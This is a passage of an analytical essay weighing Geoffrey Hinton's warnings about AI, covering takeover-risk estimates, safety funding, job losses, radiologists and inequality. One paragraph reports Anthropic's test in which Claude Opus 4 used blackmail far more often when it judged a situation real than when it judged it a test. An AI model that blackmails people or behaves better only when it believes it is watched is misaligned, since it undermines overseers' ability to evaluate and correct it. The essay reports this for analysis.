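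Hinton objected that the editorial compared existential risks with "actual" ones, as though existential risks were not actual. He had read it correctly. Its conclusion, quoted in the reply *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), dismisses "fearmongering narratives" and asks for serious discussion of "actual risks". But his objection to the wording does not address the claim about distraction. He answered that claim better with his list of six harms, five of which do not depend on a takeover.

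The claim that talk of doom helps the companies has mixed support. Huang says alarmism is hurting the industry, and he would presumably welcome it if it increased chip sales. But Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, observes that investors rushed to buy Anthropic's shares in November 2026 even though its chief executive had warned that superintelligence might wipe out humanity. The think tank Brookings took a sensible middle position in 2025, arguing that policymakers should spend most of their time on urgent harms but also need to understand the existential threat.

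### "99 to one" and the remedy

Hinton's remedy was for developers to find out by experiment, before AI became smarter than people, how it might go wrong and "whether it tries to get control". He was thus treating the fourth step of his argument as something researchers could test. He thought government could "maybe encourage" the big companies to give this work resources comparable to those they spend on making AI better.

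Anthropic's blackmail test is the kind of experiment he had in mind, but it also shows the main difficulty with such experiments, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in fewer than 7% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. A model that could recognise every test might pass them all, so these experiments could become less reliable as models become more capable and testing them matters more.

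At Collision, Hinton said that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better and one was trying to stop it from taking over. He is not reported to have given a source, and the ratio is best treated as rhetoric, though it was not wildly wrong. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research papers were on safety, which it defined much more broadly than preventing takeover. Huang guessed in 2026 that most laboratories put 80% of their effort into capability, but he meant effort inside companies, and the remainder would include safety checks of every kind. None of these figures is close to "comparable resources".

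A week after the interview, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence over the next four years, which went some way towards what Hinton wanted. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped Hinton build the 2012 image network, led the new team with Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received the promised share.

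By September 2026 Hinton evidently thought encouragement was not enough, and he wanted independent evaluators to test models for the government. He compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration's checks on medicines. Despite his scorn, Huang also supports outside safety auditors.

Guo also warned at Collision of "regulatory capture", in which rules protect established companies before AI has had a chance to improve health, education or science, Arab News reported. Hinton says regulation should be a steering wheel and not a brake, but drug approval is an awkward model for that, because trials cost so much that small firms often need a large partner. A rule that covered only the most powerful models would avoid much of this problem, since few small firms can afford to train one.

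### What a guess can support

Hinton was slow to put a number on the risk. When an interviewer asked him in March 2023 for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent" and "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. Nolan reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that by 2025 Hinton was putting the chance of a takeover at 10% to 20%, which he called a "wild guess". In July 2025, Thompson suggested about 20% within 20 years. Hinton agreed, "more or less", but added that all such numbers were "just gut feelings".

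Huang told Klein that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions were "hurtful", because they might scare young people away from college. He also said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and cited the failed one about radiologists. Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself had called estimates like his a "wild guess" a month earlier.

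Huang is right about the number, since there are no past superintelligences to count and Hinton has not published a model that produces 10% or 20%. But a confident claim that the risk is negligible has no better basis. "All" is also an exaggeration, because the blackmail test produced roughly the behaviour that Hinton had forecast in 2023, even if the researchers had set up the situation that led to it.

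The five steps are compatible with very different answers, as some invented figures show. If the second and third steps each have a 70% chance of being right, and the fourth and fifth each have a 50% chance, assuming in each case that the earlier steps are right, the chance that all four are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 12%. With 30% for each step it falls below 1%, and with 90% it rises to about 66%. Reasonable people could defend any of these inputs.

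Experience won't settle the question soon either. If the risk of a takeover were 20% over 20 years, spread evenly, there would still be about a 95% chance of no takeover in the first five years. A few years without one would therefore be very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

Hinton told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If you heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". This is a fair use of a rough number, because you would make the same decision at 2% or 20%. The same reasoning supports spending much more on safety research, which is cheap compared with what is at stake.

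It is much weaker support for giving up AI altogether. A passenger can wait for the next bus, but a world without advanced AI would lose the medical advances Hinton expects from it. Weighing those losses against the danger requires an estimate of how far a given policy would reduce the risk, and a gut feeling about the total risk doesn't provide one. When Kennedy asked in November 2026 whether AI might really exterminate humanity, Hinton left out the percentage and said there was "a significant chance".

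## Jobs and inequality: Hinton and the economists

Whether AI's benefits are worth its dangers also depends on who gets the benefits. At Collision, Thompson questioned Hinton's pessimism about work, pointing out that some economists think new technology changes what people do in their jobs rather than abolishing the jobs. According to the University of Toronto report, Hinton replied that superintelligence would be "a new situation that never happened before", and that even if chatbots replaced only office workers who produce text, that would be unprecedented too.

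The first reply applies only if AI overtakes people, as Hinton expected, and even then paid work might survive. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because an hour of her own time is worth more in court. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it could keep people in work as long as AI was more valuable doing other things. The argument fails if AI is so cheap that nobody has to choose where to use it, just as a lawyer who could copy herself for a few dollars would have a copy do the typing.

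The second reply concerns programs that already exist. The printing press put scribes out of work, and word processors eliminated most typing pools, but those machines reproduced words that a person had composed. As Hinton said, a program that composes the letter is new, although it may still have the usual effect on employment.

### From doubt to prediction

Hinton said of economists in 2023 that he was "not sure how they can confidently predict" that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, as quoted by marie. This is a modest claim about what economists know, and it could be true even if AI went on to create plenty of jobs. Predicting a net loss is much harder to justify, because it requires estimating both the jobs destroyed and the jobs created.

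By June 2025 he was making the stronger claim. He told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that for "mundane intellectual labor, AI is just going to replace everybody", according to The Singju Post's transcript, and that people who expected enough new jobs were probably wrong. In September he told the *Financial Times* that AI would "create massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits", as Ma (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*. In November he told the US senator Bernie Sanders that AI would create some jobs, but nowhere near as many as it eliminated. Fore (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, has the exchange. (*Fortune* first ran that story in December 2025, so the remarks are older than its date suggests.)

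Hinton hasn't been entirely consistent. On Bloomberg TV in October 2025, he repeated his weaker 2023 claim that it wasn't clear to him that AI would create jobs as earlier technologies had. He also told Sanders that predicting AI was like driving in fog. People could see a year or two ahead, but "10 years out, we have no idea what's going to happen". The stronger claim is therefore best read as a forecast for the next few years.

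His main new argument was that companies investing roughly a trillion dollars in data centres and chips could earn it back only by selling AI that did people's work more cheaply. The investment shows what investors hope for, but they can be wrong. The argument also leaves out employers who buy AI so that the same staff can produce more, which is profitable whenever there are customers for the extra output.

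### Letters of complaint

Anil Verma, an emeritus professor of industrial relations at the University of Toronto, made much of the economists' case to CTV News a month before the interview. He expected employers to replace individual tasks more often than whole jobs, and to do it gradually. He said earlier waves of technology had also destroyed jobs, but slowly enough for people to adapt.

*Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, develops the point about tasks by describing most jobs as "bundles of tasks that must be performed together" (quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*). Economists add that when something becomes cheaper, people usually buy more of it, which can create work for those who make it.

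Hinton gave Bartlett the example of his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes. Now a chatbot writes the reply, she checks it, and the whole process takes five. Hinton concluded that the service needs only a fifth as many people in her job.

Suppose ten people do this job, and each spends 400 minutes a day on letters. Without the chatbot, each answers 16 letters and the office answers 160. With it, each can answer 80. If the office still receives 160 letters a day, it needs two writers. If complaints double, it needs four. It needs all ten only if complaints rise fivefold, to 800. Employment falls whenever demand grows by a smaller factor than output per worker.

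Complaints are unlikely to grow that much, since people don't complain more just because complaints are easier to answer, though there may be a few more because chatbots also make them easier to write. Hinton made an exception for health care, where he thought demand was "much more elastic". If doctors became five times as efficient, people would happily have five times as much treatment for the same price. He thought most jobs were not like that, but he gave no evidence that this was true of most jobs, and much of his disagreement with the economists depends on it.

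The example also assumes that the writers only answer letters. If letters take up 60% of their time and AI can't help with the rest, the ten do six people's worth of letters and four people's worth of other work. The chatbot cuts the six to 1.2 but doesn't reduce the four, so the office still needs 5.2 people even if demand is flat. Applying Verma's distinction between tasks and jobs therefore lowers the number of posts lost from eight to about five.

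His point about gradual adoption looks weaker now. Chicago Booth Review reports that generative AI has spread faster than any earlier technology with comparable modern data, including the personal computer and the internet. Trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising an office around one, so jobs may change more slowly than the adoption figures suggest. Still, people had decades to adapt to some earlier machines and may have less time now.

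Thompson returned to the subject in a July 2025 conversation transcribed by Digital Watch. Hinton compared office workers to ditch diggers, whose jobs disappeared when one man with a mechanical digger could replace 20. Thompson answered that the digger also made houses cheaper and that industrialisation created more work overall. Hinton replied that people had moved from jobs needing strength to jobs needing intelligence, and that once machines replaced intelligence too, "what else have we got?" This is his best argument about jobs, because he identifies what made the earlier recovery possible. But it holds only if AI takes over nearly all intellectual work, and he had already misjudged once how quickly that would happen.

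### The radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists, though he said it might take ten. Ten years have now passed, and there is a shortage of radiologists that the American College of Radiology calls a "crisis". Some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

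Hinton admits the mistake. According to Digital Watch, he told Thompson in May 2024 that AI would need another five to ten years, because medicine is slow to adopt new things and he had overestimated short-term progress. In 2025 he said he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", which would move the date to about 2031, but then warned against taking the figure literally. He added that he had meant only the interpretation of images, and had never thought radiologists would stop advising patients. He may have meant that, but it is hard to reconcile with his advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if the profession will soon need far fewer people.

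He was much closer to right about the technology. The College lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared for sale in the United States, including tools that spot possible tumours and help draft reports. But a radiologist also checks the findings against the patient's history, decides how urgent they are, tells other people about them and signs the report.

An accurate program will replace a radiologist only if hospitals buy it and trust it to work without her, somebody else takes over the rest of her work, and demand for scans grows more slowly than the number each radiologist can handle. Hinton's reasoning in 2016 was almost entirely about accuracy. His later view that there is "almost no limit" to how much health care people want would have helped him, because it implies that faster radiologists should lead to more scans. The shortage of radiologists doesn't prove that this happened,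 though, since an ageing population would have needed more scans anyway.

### Employment since 2023

In December 2025 Hinton told CNN that AI was "already able to replace jobs in call centers" and would be able to replace many others in 2026, as Ma (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*. He was again forecasting what AI would be able to do, and the employment figures for 2026 are less dramatic.

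Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Nothing on that scale had begun by July 2026, though the five years were not over.

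Some of the evidence on the other side is poor. Ma cites an analysis in which job openings fell by roughly 30% after ChatGPT's launch, but American job openings had peaked in spring 2022, months before the launch, and rising interest rates were already discouraging employers from hiring.

The evidence about young workers is stronger. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a working paper from August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, which include programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the less exposed ones, even after allowing for problems at particular firms. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. A general slowdown wouldn't easily explain that difference. But the researchers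 inferred AI's effect from which jobs were exposed to it, so other causes, such as technology companies hiring too many young programmers during the pandemic, could account for part of the fall.

This is compatible with McCrory's finding, because if those young workers made up 2% of the workforce, losing 13% of their jobs would reduce total employment by only about 0.25%. The loss may matter more later, because senior staff start as juniors. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of an interview Hinton gave that October, raises the same worry about where future experienced workers will come from.

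Hinton's most specific forecast, which he gave Thompson in July 2025, was that call centres would end up with "very few people supervising AIs". Customer service is one of the exposed occupations in the payroll study, so its results are consistent with an early move in that direction. But the study found a relative fall in employment of 13% among the youngest workers across all the most exposed occupations, which is much smaller than the fall Hinton forecast for call centres.

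### Why plumbing?

When Thompson asked at Collision what careers young people should plan for, Hinton answered "plumbing". He explained with a story about carpenters, which Boran quotes. Making furniture is fun but "a complete dead loss", because machines can do it. Carpenters are still useful for repairs and for fitting shelves into old houses where things "aren't quite square".

Hinton expected jobs like plumbing to survive AI "for a long time" because they take both adaptability and physical skill. A plumber has to find the leak, perhaps behind a wall that somebody altered 40 years ago, and then get to it, whereas a furniture factory can make sure that every table leg reaches the machine in the same position.

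Hinton was partly joking about plumbing, although Engadget told its readers he wasn't kidding. Thompson recalled in 2024 that just before they went on stage in Toronto, Hinton had told Thompson's 14-year-old son to become a plumber. Hinton said he had been "somewhat humorous", but he did think plumbing would last longer than most professions, because AI was worst at physical manipulation.

In July 2025 the son was choosing a college, and Thompson asked again. Hinton recommended an education that makes you "good at thinking, rather than a particular skill", with some mathematics and science. A month earlier he had told Bartlett that plumbing was a good bet. Choosing plumbing means betting that machines will learn it last, while a general education suits someone who can't predict which jobs machines will take over. Since Hinton's prediction about radiologists was wrong, a general education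 is probably the wiser advice for a 17-year-old.

The order in which AI has affected jobs so far supports his reasoning about plumbers. Its clearest effects have been on jobs done at a screen, and Huxiu also describes AI as starting with well-defined digital tasks such as junior programming and data analysis. Driverless taxis show that a job isn't safe just because it is physical, but roads are far more standardised than the spaces where plumbers work. When the robot maker 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide the machine remotely through chores it couldn't yet do. Hinton said in 2024 that AI's physical skills were "getting better quickly", so AI may just take longer to reach plumbers' work.

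Training as a plumber is also much better advice for one person than for a whole workforce. The United States has about half a million plumbers and pipefitters and about 2.8 million customer service representatives. If one in five of those representatives retrained as plumbers, the number of plumbers would roughly double, but the amount of plumbing work would stay the same.

### Who gets the gains

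Hinton expected AI to raise productivity enormously and its owners to keep the proceeds. "The wealth isn't going to go to the people doing the work," he said at Collision, according to Arab News. Accounts of the session disagree about whether he also said that the poor would become poorer, but in September 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would make "a few people much richer and most people poorer".

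The complaints office shows how this could happen. Suppose its ten writers each earn $40,000 a year, and the employer keeps two of them and pays $20,000 a year for the chatbot. The employer saves $300,000 a year, and eight people lose their income. But the owners don't necessarily keep the savings. Competition might force a company to cut its prices, and a public health service could spend the money on treatment.

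Hinton's conclusion therefore depends on workers having little bargaining power and on there being too little competition to make companies pass on their savings. Both are plausible, since eight unemployed writers would compete for the two remaining posts and few companies can afford to build the most powerful models. He doesn't think either is inevitable. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying about the replacement of workers, "That's not AI's fault. That is the capitalist system." He told Bartlett that in a society that shared things fairly, higher productivity would make everybody better off.

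Thompson put contrary evidence to Hinton in July 2025. Data from call centres suggested that AI improved everybody's work, and that the lowest-paid improved most. He didn't name the study, but he almost certainly meant *Generative AI at Work*, which Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond first circulated in 2023. They studied 5,179 customer-support agents while a software company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could ignore. Problems solved per hour rose 14% on average and 34% among new and less skilled agents, but hardly at all among the most experienced.

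This is good evidence that AI can narrow the gap between workers. Hinton was mainly worried about the gap between workers and owners, which the study did not measure. If the number of calls stays the same, a 14% rise in output per hour lets the company manage with about 12% fewer agents. The company also has less reason to pay extra for experience if a beginner with the assistant can do nearly as well. And the least skilled agents benefit from an assistant only if they keep their jobs, whereas Hinton expected AI to take most of the calls itself. He began his answer by saying that he was "a scientist, not an economist". He was more hopeful about education, and in 2024 he agreed that AI tutors would make opportunities more equal.

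At Collision, Hinton also gave a one-word remedy for inequality, "socialism", according to Engadget. He seems to have meant redistribution, not state ownership of industry. Around that time he visited Downing Street and told advisers to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work. "Just don't tell Sunak it's called socialism," he said, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. In 2024 he told Thompson that he hadn't realised until he was leaving Downing Street that he had been recommending socialism in front of a huge picture of Margaret Thatcher.

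By June 2025 Hinton was calling a basic income "a good start", because it would stop people starving. But he thought that many people would lose their dignity along with their jobs, and money wouldn't replace it. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would also cost more than $3 trillion a year, over half of federal revenue. A tax on AI profits could cover some of that in the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are, but it wouldn't help a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to their software unless some of the money was sent abroad.
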